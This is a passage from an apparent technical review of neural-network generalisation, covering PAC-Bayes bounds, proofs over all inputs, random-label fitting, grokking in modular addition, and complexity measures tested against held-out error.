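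Suppose one model gives every example a probability of 0.7, and another gives the first ten examples a probability of 0.01 each and all later ones 0.95. Over 100 examples, the first model needs 51 bits and the second 73, so the first has the higher marginal likelihood. Yet the second will do better on example 101. Lotfi and colleagues suggest scoring only the later examples, a measure they call the conditional marginal likelihood. Without the first ten examples, the second model needs 7 bits and the first 46. This is a sensible repair, but it makes the measure much more like an ordinary held-out test, with the later examples as the held-out data.

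### Bounds on held-out error

*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks (2023)* defends the marginal likelihood on the grounds that a high value guarantees something about new data. The guarantee comes from PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), theorems that give an upper limit on the error on unseen examples using only the training data and a prior. They also apply outside Bayesian statistics.

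The simplest bound of this kind needs no prior. It corrects Hoeffding's inequality for selection by multiplying the failure probability by the number of candidates, as one can with a validation set. In *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, Alquier (2021) considers 100 classifiers, the best of which misclassifies 26% of 1,000 examples. With 95% confidence, its true error is below 32.2%, even though the same examples were used to choose and score it.

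Counting candidates gives no useful guarantee for neural networks. Alquier's next example is a small network with 100 hidden units that classifies images of 100 by 100 pixels and whose weights are all either +1 or −1. It has about 2 to the power 1,000,100 possible settings. Even if it labels all 10,000 training images correctly, the formula only guarantees an error rate below 5.9, or 590%. (The tutorial gives 13.58, which seems to be an arithmetic error.) Statisticians call such a bound vacuous, since no error rate can exceed 1.

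PAC-Bayes bounds replace the number of candidates with a measure of how far training moved. Before seeing the data, the researcher fixes a prior π over settings of the weights. Training then produces another distribution ρ, which may depend on the data in any way at all. In a version due to the statistician Olivier Catoni, the researcher also fixes a positive number λ in advance. With probability at least 1 − ε over the draw of n independent training examples, every ρ satisfies

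true error ≤ training error + λ/(8n) + [KL(ρ‖π) + log(1/ε)] / λ

where both errors are averages over networks drawn from ρ. KL(ρ‖π), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average under ρ of log(ρ/π). It is zero if training left the prior unchanged, and large if training settled on weights to which the prior gave little probability.

This works without a test set because the researcher chose π without looking at the training examples. For a network drawn from π, the training set is held-out data, so Hoeffding's argument applies to it. The KL term loosens the bound more as the distribution that training produced diverges further from π.

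*How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues, 2025) works through a case with two predictors and 500 examples. One predictor makes no mistakes and the other is wrong half the time. The prior gives each a probability of one half, and training moves nearly all the probability to the perfect one, so the KL divergence is about log 2, or 0.69. With λ = 100 and ε = 0.05, the bound on the true error is 0 + 0.025 + (0.69 + 3.00)/100, or 0.062. The true error is therefore below 6.2% with 95% confidence, and the calculation uses no held-out examples.

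With the best choice of λ, the terms added to the training error equal √[(KL + log(1/ε)) / (2n)]. With 10,000 examples, KL must stay below about 197 to keep these terms within ten percentage points. If training picks out a single setting of Alquier's small network and the prior gives all settings equal weight, KL is about 693,000. A useful bound needs either a prior that already favours the kind of network training finds or a ρ that spreads over many settings. The researcher can't get such a prior from the training results, because, as *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI (2025)* states, the prior has to be independent of the training data.

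It also matters which network a bound covers. According to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification (2025)*, many informative bounds apply to a network with random weights or to a compressed copy, such as a version of the language model Llama 2 with its weights rounded to two bits each. The original network may behave differently. Whether the bounds are tight enough to be useful is a separate, empirical question. Researchers are still extending them. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges (2026)* computes them without held-out data for language models used as judges.

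A bound may also do little to explain why a network generalises. Picard-Weibel and colleagues prove that, for most bounds of this type, the best obtainable guarantee depends only on how training error is distributed under the prior. A low bound then means the prior gave enough probability to networks with few training errors. It doesn't explain why those networks make few errors or how any of them works inside.

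### Checking every possible input

A test on a sample of inputs has sampling error, but for a small enough task, a researcher can test every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small networks to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. They trained each network on 384,000 random inputs, less than 2.5% of the total, then ran it on all 16.8 million. The average accuracy was 99.92%. This figure has no sampling error, and it covers every input left out of training.

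Running the network on every possible input doesn't reveal its mechanism, and it soon becomes impossible. With inputs of 20 numbers instead of four, it would take about 2¹⁴⁸ arithmetic operations. Gross and colleagues therefore looked for shorter proofs that use an explanation of the network. They found from its weights that the network attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copies the number it attends to most.

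One of their proofs uses the fact that if a network of this type is right on certain simple inputs, with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on more varied ones. The proof therefore checks only the simple inputs and assumes the least favourable order of the numbers. It takes about 2²⁵ operations instead of 2⁴⁷, some four million times fewer, and guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.3%. For 20 numbers, the same method runs in under two minutes and guarantees 88.4%. Even shorter proofs rely more on the explanation and assume the worst case for everything it leaves out. They take about 2²¹ operations for the original task, but the best of the main variants guarantees only about 70%.

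One way to grade an explanation is by the gap between guaranteed and actual accuracy. If the explanation describes the weights well, worst-case assumptions about the rest lower the guarantee only slightly. Gross and colleagues found that, among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was usually tighter for networks that matched the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* recommends the method because it favors explanations that are both accurate and simple. A proof based on the weights can therefore support a claimed mechanism without any held-out inputs.

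The method needs a task in which every input has a defined right answer. Finding the largest of four numbers is such a task, but nobody can write down all possible images of digits with their correct labels. Small approximation errors are another obstacle, because a proof must assume that they add up in the worst possible way unless someone can show otherwise. In one attempt by Gross and colleagues, this assumption left the proof with no guarantee, although the actual errors were small. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features (2026)*, researchers have since obtained useful proofs for networks that do modular addition (arithmetic that wraps round, as on a clock) and related operations, which are still tasks with exact rules.

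In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) prove a more modest result about image networks. For a given set of images, they certify that a circuit's output stays within a fixed distance of the full network's output on every slightly altered version of those images. The proof covers infinitely many inputs, which no sample could, but all of them are close to the starting images. Testing whether the circuit matches the network on very different images still requires held-out data.

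### When the training loss is a held-out loss

When a network sees each training example only once, in random order, its training loss is also a held-out loss. At each step, the computer calculates the loss on a new example before adjusting the weights, so the weights do not yet depend on that example. The average loss over the last thousand steps estimates how well the network does on new examples, though it is slightly out of date because the weights have changed in the meantime. Developers have often trained large language models in a single pass, or nearly so.

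The sum of these losses resembles the Bayesian running score, but uses the current weights instead of a full distribution over weights. Lyle, Schut and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection*, describe the log marginal likelihood as the area under a training curve. For linear models and infinitely wide networks, they prove that a suitable sum of training losses gives a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood. For ordinary networks, they only conjecture a similar connection.

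The argument fails when examples are duplicated, because the second copy of an example is no longer new. In the experiment by Gross and colleagues, 384,000 random draws from 16.8 million inputs would include about 4,400 repeats, or 1.1%, which is too few to matter much. Text from the web contains many more copies, such as reprinted news stories, software licences and famous quotations. Suppose a network has a loss of 3.0 on new passages and 0.5 on passages it has already seen, and that 20% of passages are copies. The running average is then 2.5. That is a fair estimate of the loss on another random draw from the same text, copies included, but it is too low for new writing. Seldin's birthday program had the same problem because its score also mixed seen and unseen cases.

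Removing exact copies is fairly easy, but paraphrases and lightly edited versions are harder to find. A second training pass over the data also repeats every example.

### Where the views part

Leakage is a problem for all three views because each relies on some data being really unseen. The views differ on five questions.

1. Can a network fit every training example without learning the rule? If it can, supporters of the prediction view have a reason to distrust evidence from the training set in general. Supporters of training-data evidence would distrust only the raw fit, and would still trust scores that charge for flexibility, as the marginal likelihood and the KL term do.

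2. Can measurements on the training data replace a held-out test? The theorems show that they can in principle. On the prediction view, a measurement earns that role only by predicting the generalisation gaps of networks that nobody used to devise it.

3. Do theories of learning predict networks they were not built on? For the prediction view this is the main test of a theory. Someone who has a proof might accept the theory for any network that meets the proof's assumptions. On the causal view, a researcher should also change the supposed cause, such as the size of the weights, and see whether the gap changes with it.

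4. Do explanations of a trained network hold on inputs they were not found on? The prediction and causal views both require this. A proof over all inputs would make the test unnecessary, but only where such a proof is feasible.

5. Does success on held-out data show which mechanism is at work? On the causal view it does not, unless the test includes interventions or changed conditions. A supporter of the prediction view can answer that a wide enough range of new cases will usually expose a wrong mechanism, and that a difference which never affects any prediction may not be worth arguing about.

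## Can a network fit every training example without learning the rule?

Yes, and it can happen with ordinary training. Most of the evidence comes from two experiments. In one, researchers gave photographs random labels, so there was no rule to learn, and networks still fitted the labels. In the other, networks were trained on addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, and they memorised the training examples long before they learned the rule.

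### Random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained the network of about 1.6 million weights that Hardt and Recht describe. It was a small version of the image-recognition network Inception. They first trained it on photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection with their true labels, which came from ten categories including cats, ships and trucks. Then they replaced every training label with a category drawn at random and trained a new copy, keeping the architecture, step sizes and all other settings the same. One cat might now be labelled a truck and another a frog, and each image kept its random label throughout training.

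They repeated this with other networks and with ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. The table gives accuracy in per cent for runs without two common precautions, weight decay (which pulls every weight slightly towards zero during training) and data augmentation (which adds altered copies of the training images).

| Network and images | True labels, training | True labels, test | Random labels, training | Random labels, test |
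|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 85.75 | 100 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| One hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |
| Larger Inception, ImageNet | 99.53 | 59.80 | 95.20 | 0.11 |

After training on random labels, the networks did no better than guessing on the test images, with accuracy of about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet, because random labels carry no information about new photographs. Surprisingly, the networks still reached high training accuracy, and training took at most a few times longer than with the correct labels, even though there was no rule to learn. On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues did not even adjust the settings to suit the random labels.

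In further runs, they randomised each CIFAR-10 label with a probability that they varied from 0 to 1 between runs. The networks fitted every version of the training set perfectly, but test error rose steadily to 90% as the probability increased. A network with 100% training accuracy could therefore have any test accuracy from the best score down to chance.

The researchers also kept the correct labels and changed the images. They shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, shuffled each image differently, or replaced the images with random noise. The networks fitted the training data in all three cases. They began to fit the noise sooner than they began to fit random labels on real photographs. This may be because two noise images differ more than two photographs of cats do, which makes it easier to give them different labels.

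Zhang and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n different examples, each consisting of d numbers. The first d weights turn each example into a single number, which places the examples in order along a line. Each hidden unit starts to respond just before one of the examples. The output weights can therefore be set in order, each giving the next example exactly the right value without changing the values of earlier ones. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, this takes 102,352 weights, and Inception has sixteen times as many. The proof shows only that such weights exist, so the experiment was needed to test whether training would find them.

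When a network has memorised random labels, its predictions on new images seem to depend on its starting weights. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) compares networks that fit the same random labels from different starting weights. They necessarily agree on the training images, but the paper reports that they differ substantially on others. If they had all learned one shared rule, such as copying the label of the most similar training image by the same measure of similarity, they would have agreed on new images too.

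### What the random labels rule out

The two Inception runs differ only in their labels. Both networks have the same number of weights, and training adjusts those weights in the same way, so neither fact can explain why one network generalises and the other, with 9.78% test accuracy, doesn't.

This argument undermined three well-known ways of guaranteeing a small generalisation gap. The oldest uses the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. For a task with two categories, it is the size of the largest set of examples that networks of a given design can label in every possible way. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that if the VC dimension is finite, then given enough training data, training error will probably be close to true error for every network of that design at once. This requires many more examples than the VC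 dimension. A design that can fit 50,000 images with any labels has a VC dimension of at least 50,000, so a training set of that size is too small for the guarantee to apply.

Rademacher complexity measures the same flexibility on a particular set of inputs. For n examples it is

R = E[ max over h of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

where each σᵢ is +1 or −1 by the toss of a fair coin, h(xᵢ) is the answer (+1 or −1) that a network h gives to example i, and E is the average over all the tosses. The formula describes a random-label experiment: toss coins for the labels, find the network that matches them best, and record its matches minus its mismatches as a share of n. A single fixed network averages 0, and a design that can match any labels scores 1. The 1,000 useless features from the coin-toss example score about 0.45, because the best of them matches 36.3 of the 50 labels on average. Zhang and colleagues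 expect the value for their networks to be close to 1, and then the bound on the generalisation gap allows any gap at all.

The uniform stability of a training procedure is a limit on how much the loss on any example can change when one training example is replaced. A small limit guarantees that the gap between training and test performance is small on average. But the limit has to hold for every possible training set, so it is the same for true and random labels. The procedure that produced a 14-point gap on true labels produced a 90-point gap on random ones, so its limit can't be small enough to explain the 14-point gap.

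Explicit precautions against overfitting don't explain the difference either. The ImageNet network still fitted 91.18% of the random labels when trained with weight decay and dropout (switching off random units during training). When trained on true labels without any precautions, it still classified 59.80% of test photographs correctly. The one exception was AlexNet with weight decay, which failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10.

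A network's design still clearly matters when there is something to learn. With true labels and perfect training accuracy, Inception beat the network with one hidden layer by 35 points on the test set. The random-label runs show only that a property of the design isn't sufficient by itself for good performance on new data. They don't rule out explanations based on the labels or the trained weights, such as the KL term in a PAC-Bayes bound, because these differ between the true-label and random-label runs. According to many recent explanations, training tends to find the "simplest" of the networks that fit. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theorems are about the simplicity of a whole class of models, and that no theorem yet connects the simplicity of a single trained network with good performance on new data.

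### Grokking

A network that memorises random labels has not missed a rule, because there is none to learn. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, studied tasks that have an exact rule. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to fill in tables such as division modulo 97. In this arithmetic the only numbers are 0 to 96, and x/y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no hint of its size or order. They trained it on half of the 9,312 possible equations and held out the other half.

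Training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Held-out accuracy barely improved for 100,000 steps and approached 100% only near step 1,000,000. Power and colleagues named this late rise "grokking". At 50,000 steps, the held-out score would have correctly shown that the network had only memorised its training examples, but it could not have shown that the same network would learn to divide if training continued.

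The delay between fitting the training examples and learning the rule depends on the amount of data. With large training sets, training and held-out accuracy rose almost together. On another task, near the smallest amount of data that worked, removing one percentage point of the data raised the median time to learn the rule by 40–50%. Some rules were too hard to learn, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, where the networks only memorised the training examples even when given 95% of the table.

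In some cases the training data don't determine the missing answers. Ootani (2026), in *Small Enough to Know Everything*, trained transformers to add two digits modulo 10 and held out every equation containing certain digits in a given position. A network that has never seen the symbol 7 in that position can't learn what it means there. Ootani calculated the highest expected accuracy any program could achieve on the held-out equations: 100% with no digits removed, then 71%, 43% and 14% with one, two and three removed. None of the 144 runs, with networks of 12,000 to 50 million weights, finished significantly above its ceiling. Four runs appeared to exceed it when judged by their highest score during training, but this was a selection effect, since each run produced about 150 scores on only 30 held-out equations. A claim that a small network "grokked" therefore should not rest on its highest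 score during training.

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what a one-layer transformer had learned from training on addition modulo 113, in which 100 + 50 = 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 (113²) possible pairs of numbers, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. The network had memorised its training pairs after about 1,400 epochs (passes through the training set), but its accuracy on the held-out pairs stayed low until nearly epoch 10,000, and then rose to almost 100%.

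### How the network adds

The network adds numbers by representing each one as an angle, adding the angles, and comparing the result with the angle of every possible answer. At frequency k, increasing a number by one adds w = 2πk/113 to its angle, which is k/113 of a full turn. The network Nanda and colleagues studied in most detail does this at five frequencies: k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

1. It looks up cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) for the two inputs a and b.

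2. It multiplies these values together and combines the products to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. For each possible answer c, it calculates

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This is 1, the highest possible value, when c is the right answer.

The network then computes a weighted sum of these cosines over the five frequencies for each of the 113 possible answers. These sums are its logits, or scores, and the network outputs the answer with the highest score.

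Addition modulo 5 is small enough to work through by hand. For example, 3 + 4 is 7, which wraps round to 2. At frequency 1, each step is a fifth of a turn, or 72°, so 3 becomes 216°, with cosine −0.809 and sine −0.588, and 4 becomes 288°, with cosine 0.309 and sine −0.951. The cosine of the sum is (−0.809)(0.309) − (−0.588)(−0.951) = −0.809, and the sine is (−0.588)(0.309) + (−0.809)(−0.951) = 0.588. These are the cosine and sine of 144°, the angle for 2. The first row of scores below comes from comparing 144° with the angle of each possible answer. The second row comes from the same calculation at frequency 2, where each step is 144°.

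| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Frequency 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Either frequency alone is enough to identify the right answer, but the total separates it more clearly from the others. The clearer separation matters more with 113 numbers. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, almost as much as the right one, but −0.990 at frequency 35. If all five frequencies had equal weight, the right answer would total 5 and this wrong one about 1.4.

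Nanda and colleagues supported this account with measurements and interventions. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's logits. When they removed the five frequencies from the logits, performance fell to chance. When they removed everything else, the loss on held-out pairs fell by 70%, so the other components had been a slight hindrance. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same method with three or four frequencies each, though not the same ones. (Researchers call this method the "clock", to distinguish it from a variant, the "pizza", that other networks learn.)

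Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, trace the sines and cosines to the addition table. Adding one to either input shifts the answer by one place, and a wave shifted by one place keeps its frequency. In their simplified equations for early training, each frequency therefore grows independently of the others.

### Restricted and excluded loss

Once they knew the final algorithm, Nanda and colleagues examined saved copies of the network from earlier in training to see when the algorithm had appeared. They used two measures. Each changes the logits and then calculates the loss, which here is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right answer.

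Restricted loss is measured after removing everything except the key frequencies and a constant. A low restricted loss means the adding circuit can already solve the task when nothing interferes with it. Restricted loss began to fall well before the ordinary held-out loss did.

Nanda and colleagues calculated excluded loss, the loss after removing only the key frequencies, on the training pairs. At this stage the network gets every training pair right whether it memorises or adds, but excluded loss can still distinguish the two because it depends on which parts of the network produce the right answers. Memorised answers are spread thinly over all the frequencies, so removing the five key ones does little harm. If the network is adding, it relies on those five, and removing them makes its training answers wrong.

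Suppose the right answer always has a logit of 10 and the other 112 answers have logits of 0. The training loss is then 0.005, whether the 10 points come from memorising weights, the circuit or both. The excluded loss, which leaves out the circuit's contribution, is also 0.005 if memorising weights supply all 10 points. It rises to 0.56 if they supply five and the circuit supplies the other five, and to 4.73 if the circuit supplies all 10, the same as for guessing evenly among 113 answers.

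The real curves divide training into three phases. Up to about epoch 1,400, training loss and excluded loss fell together, as expected of memorising. From then until about epoch 9,400, excluded loss rose while the ordinary training and held-out losses stayed flat, so the circuit was taking over the training answers without changing either score. Held-out accuracy stayed low because the memorising weights were still there, and their contributions, which were useless on unseen pairs, outweighed the circuit's. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, the network lost the memorising weights and held-out loss dropped suddenly.

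Nanda and colleagues attribute both later phases, circuit formation and cleanup, to weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. The circuit needs smaller weights than memorising thousands of answers does, so weight decay favours the circuit once the training loss is near zero. The sum of the squared weights fell during circuit formation and fell faster during cleanup, as it should if this explanation is correct. Their networks never grokked without weight decay or another form of regularisation.

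A serious limitation of excluded loss as a substitute for held-out data is that it requires prior knowledge of the solution. Nanda and colleagues found the key frequencies by studying a trained network that they already knew could add. They mention a version that needs less hindsight, which removes each of the 56 possible frequencies in turn and takes the highest loss, but it still assumes that the solution consists of frequencies. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) proposes measures that require no knowledge of the task's algebra. It reports that these measures also reveal hidden progress on several of these tasks, though they are harder to interpret as steps of an algorithm.

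### From memorising to the rule

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler two-layer network that adds modulo 23. Each hidden unit starts as a random mixture of all 11 possible frequencies, which then compete. The frequency that starts out strongest and has the best-aligned input and output waves wins. In their account, the memorising network already contains these waves in a rough form. The network starts to generalise while training still pushes the waves to grow and weight decay removes the losing frequencies. After about step 10,000, weight decay dominates and slowly removes what remains of them. On this account, the network refines what it has already learned rather than building a separate memory and later discarding it whole.

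Their experiment also shows that a network can answer some held-out examples correctly by memorising the training set. This network adds its two inputs' representations together, so it always gives 3 + 8 and 8 + 3 the same answer. With 75% of the pairs in the training set, about 72% of the held-out pairs also appear there in reverse order. After memorising, the network got those pairs right and failed on pairs that were new in both orders, but a single held-out score combined the two groups.

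Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, looked for hidden change by disturbing the training. In their main task, the network decides whether two whole numbers are both odd or both even, rather than one of each. At many points after the network had memorised its training set, they copied the entire state of training, briefly raised or lowered the weight decay, returned it to its original value, and recorded when the copy learned the rule. They trained 239,260 such copies over three tasks. In one typical run, the network fitted its training set by epoch 375 and reached 95% held-out accuracy around epoch 9,600. Disturbances before about epoch 5,000 had no consistent effect. Soon afterwards, while held-out accuracy in the undisturbed run was still at chance, larger increases in weight decay made the copy learn the rule earlier, and larger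 decreases made it learn the rule later.

So something inside the network had changed long before its scores did. It was probably not the overall size of the weights, which stayed within about 4% of its earlier value all that time, whereas it fell steadily in the network that learned to add. Restricted loss was also much less useful on the odd-or-even task. Lin and Wang's adapted version began to fall only about 50 epochs before the ordinary held-out loss.

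An internal change that comes before grokking need not cause it. The first version of *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (2026) described one such change, a synchronisation of the network's waves, as a causal precursor. The revised version withdraws that claim because the supporting experiment had changed the weight decay, not the synchronisation. It also reports that synchronisation is a poor predictor of when grokking occurs.

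Grokking doesn't always require weight decay. Power and colleagues used none in their million-step run, and Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, prove that grokking can happen without it in a model simple enough to solve with equations. Each example has one faint feature that always gives the right label and hundreds of strong features that are pure noise. With 400 examples and 360 noise features, some weighted combination of the noise matches almost all the training labels by chance, and training finds it quickly. The weight on the faint feature grows much more slowly, in a time roughly proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the feature's strength. The model fits its training set through chance correlations first, and predicts well only once the weight on the real feature has grown enough to outweigh the noise. Too much weight decay prevents this. These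 results make it unlikely that all grokking has a single cause.

### Memorising and adding at the same time

Two experiments from 2026 combine random labels with modular addition. Wang and colleagues trained a two-layer network on 80% of an addition table after replacing 10% of the training labels with random numbers. They varied only the strength of the weight decay. Without weight decay, the network fitted all the training labels, including the wrong ones, but got 0% of the held-out sums right. At a strength of 0.0001, it reached nearly 100% accuracy on the correct labels, the wrong labels and the held-out sums. At 0.0005, it learned to add and did not fit the wrong labels. At 0.001, training failed.

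The first two networks have nearly the same training accuracy, although only one of them can add. The third can also add, but its training accuracy is only about 90% because it answers correctly where the labels are wrong. Ranking the networks by training accuracy would therefore put it below the one that can't add.

In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained a network on half of the table for addition modulo 113, with up to 80% of the training labels wrong. At 80%, the network saw about 5,100 wrong sums and 1,300 right ones. It memorised the wrong sums and did badly on held-out pairs. Liu and Lu then deleted all but the strongest frequency in each hidden unit. The reduced network added held-out pairs almost perfectly, while the deleted frequencies had stored most of the wrong answers.

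The filter could not have supplied the rule alone, although choosing it relied on knowing what an adding network looks like. For a unit to contribute correctly, the shifts of its two input waves must also add up to the shift of its output wave. The filter leaves those shifts as training set them, and Liu and Lu found that they did add up. The network had therefore learned to add, but its memorised answers hid this. A poor held-out score shows that a network doesn't use a rule successfully, but the rule may still be present in its weights.

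Sorting whole hidden units by whether they memorised or added worked less well than sorting frequencies, because most units did some of both. Liu and Lu also found that, early in training, networks fitted wrong labels slightly faster than correct ones, on MNIST digits as well as on sums. Other researchers had reported the reverse, that networks learn typical examples first, and had therefore recommended stopping training early. The results may differ because Liu and Lu updated the weights on the whole training set at once instead of on small batches.

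### What internal measurements can add

Measurements inside a network can sometimes distinguish memorising from learning a rule when training accuracy can't, even if they use only training data or the weights. Excluded loss is one such measurement. *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality* (2026) uses another to compare two networks trained on MNIST, one with true labels and one with shuffled labels. Both had training accuracy above 99%, but their test accuracies were 98.3% and 9.9% respectively. The paper measures the eigenvalues of the first layer's weights, which describe how strongly the layer responds to different patterns of input. A layer with random weights has eigenvalues within a predictable range. After training on true labels, 6.4% of the eigenvalues lay outside that range, compared with 76% after training on shuffled labels. The difference remained when the networks were compared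 at the same training loss.

A second measurement on the same weights, a ratio comparing the sizes of adjacent gaps between eigenvalues, was 0.53 for both networks and for an untrained one. Researchers cannot tell from the training data which measurement to trust. They know that the share of unusual eigenvalues is informative here because they had already tested both networks on held-out digits.

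## Can measurements on the training data replace a held-out test?

The share of unusual eigenvalues is one of many numbers that might show how well a trained network will do on new data. Such a number, called a complexity measure, is computed from the trained weights and the training data, without held-out examples. Researchers expect networks with lower values to have smaller generalisation gaps. A reliable measure would let developers train on all their data, and it might also help to explain why a network generalises. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, point out that a test score gives a precise estimate of the error but is "essentially silent" as a theory of generalisation.

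### The main kinds of measure

- The parameter count is the number of weights.
- The parameter norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The distance from initialisation is the same calculation applied to the changes that training made.
- The spectral norm of a layer is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch an input. The product over all layers limits how strongly the network can react to a small change in its input.
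- For the path norm, one multiplies the squared weights along each path from an input to an output, adds up the products for all paths, and takes the square root.
- The margin on an example is the score of the right answer minus the highest score of a wrong one. A large margin should be good, so researchers use its inverse as the measure.
- Sharpness is the rise in training loss when someone changes the weights slightly, either at random or in the most damaging direction.
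- PAC-Bayes measures come from the KL term, the penalty for how far training moved from a prior. In common versions, the main ingredient is the size of the weights divided by the size of the changes that the network can absorb.

All of these except the parameter count depend on the weights that training found, so the random-label experiments don't rule them out as explanations.

### Bounds that rise as the error falls

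Several theorems published in 2017 and 2018 combine these quantities into an upper limit on the generalisation gap. Leaving out constants, the limit has the form

(product of spectral norms × distance from initialisation) / (margin × √n)

where n is the number of training examples. If the top line stayed the same, four times as much data would halve the limit.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested whether the norms used in generalisation bounds stay the same as the training set grows. They trained five-layer networks on between 128 and 32,768 MNIST digits, updating the weights after each example, until 99% of the training digits had a margin of at least 10. Test error fell roughly as n^−0.43, where n is the number of training digits. But the distance from initialisation grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the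 product of spectral norms grew about in proportion to n. As a result, the two published bounds they plotted rose at least as fast as n^0.68. From the smallest training set to the largest, test error fell by a factor of about 11, while the bounds rose by a factor of more than 40.

These bounds grew with more training data, even though test error fell. This weakens a common defence of bounds that are too large to guarantee anything, which is that they still show what generalisation depends on. The bounds behaved better when training used larger batches, so the failure isn't universal, but test error fell with more data whether or not the bounds did.

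### One gradient step and reversed noise

Nagarajan and Kolter then built a simple case in which no bound of the usual type can work. Each input has two parts. The first is a signal, 2u for one class and −2u for the other, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The second is D random numbers, unrelated to the class, each with mean 0 and variance 32/D. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the input and outputs its sign, +1 or −1. The weights start at zero, and training takes a single gradient step, which sets them to the sum of all the training inputs, each multiplied by its label y (+1 or −1).

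The signal weights are 2nu, because each of the n training examples contributes 2u after being multiplied by its label. The noise weights are the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. The classifier is right about an input when the classifier's total for that input, multiplied by the true label, is positive.

The signal always contributes 2nu · 2u = 4n‖u‖², which is 4. The noise's contribution depends on the input. A new input's noise is unrelated to the noise stored in the weights, so its contribution averages 0, with a standard deviation of 32√(n/D). This is about 1 with 1,000 training examples and a million noise dimensions. For a training input, the weights contain its own noise vector. The dot product of that vector with itself is the sum of D squares averaging 32/D each, or about 32. If we reverse the sign of the input's noise, the contribution becomes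 about −32.

| Input | Signal | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | about 4 |
| Training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

The classifier gets a new example wrong only if the noise falls about four standard deviations below its average, which happens about 4 times in 100,000. It gets every reversed training example wrong. (The 32 in the variance matters. With a variance of 1/D, the reversed examples would total 4 − 1 = 3, and the classifier would get them right.)

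This defeats two-sided uniform convergence, the technique behind most published bounds. For all but a small share δ of the possible datasets, such a bound limits, for every classifier in some class at once, the difference in either direction between the classifier's true error and its error on the dataset. The theorist can discard unlucky datasets, but must discard the same ones for every classifier.

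The noise is symmetric around zero, so the reversed training set is exactly as probable as the original. If the theorist discards a quarter of all datasets as unusual, at most another quarter can have a reversal among the discarded ones, so at least half of all datasets remain along with their reversals. A classifier trained on one of these has a true error near 0 and an error of 1 on the reversed set. The bound has to cover that difference, so it must be close to 1, which guarantees almost nothing. Restricting the class to the classifiers that training actually produces doesn't help, because the argument uses only those.

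Nagarajan and Kolter show that existing PAC-Bayes bounds have the same problem, although theorists usually state them as one-sided. Their result does not cover truly one-sided bounds or training with weight decay. One could prove a good bound after setting the noise weights to zero, but it would apply to a different classifier.

A real network behaved the same way. Nagarajan and Kolter trained a network with 100,000 hidden units to distinguish points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. Its test error fell as the training set grew from about 4,000 points to 65,000. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, and the network got all the moved points wrong. Its boundary between the classes bulged around each training point but ran between the spheres almost everywhere else. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn something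 simple on a large scale, with complicated detail around the training examples that hardly affects new ones.

### Ranking ten thousand networks

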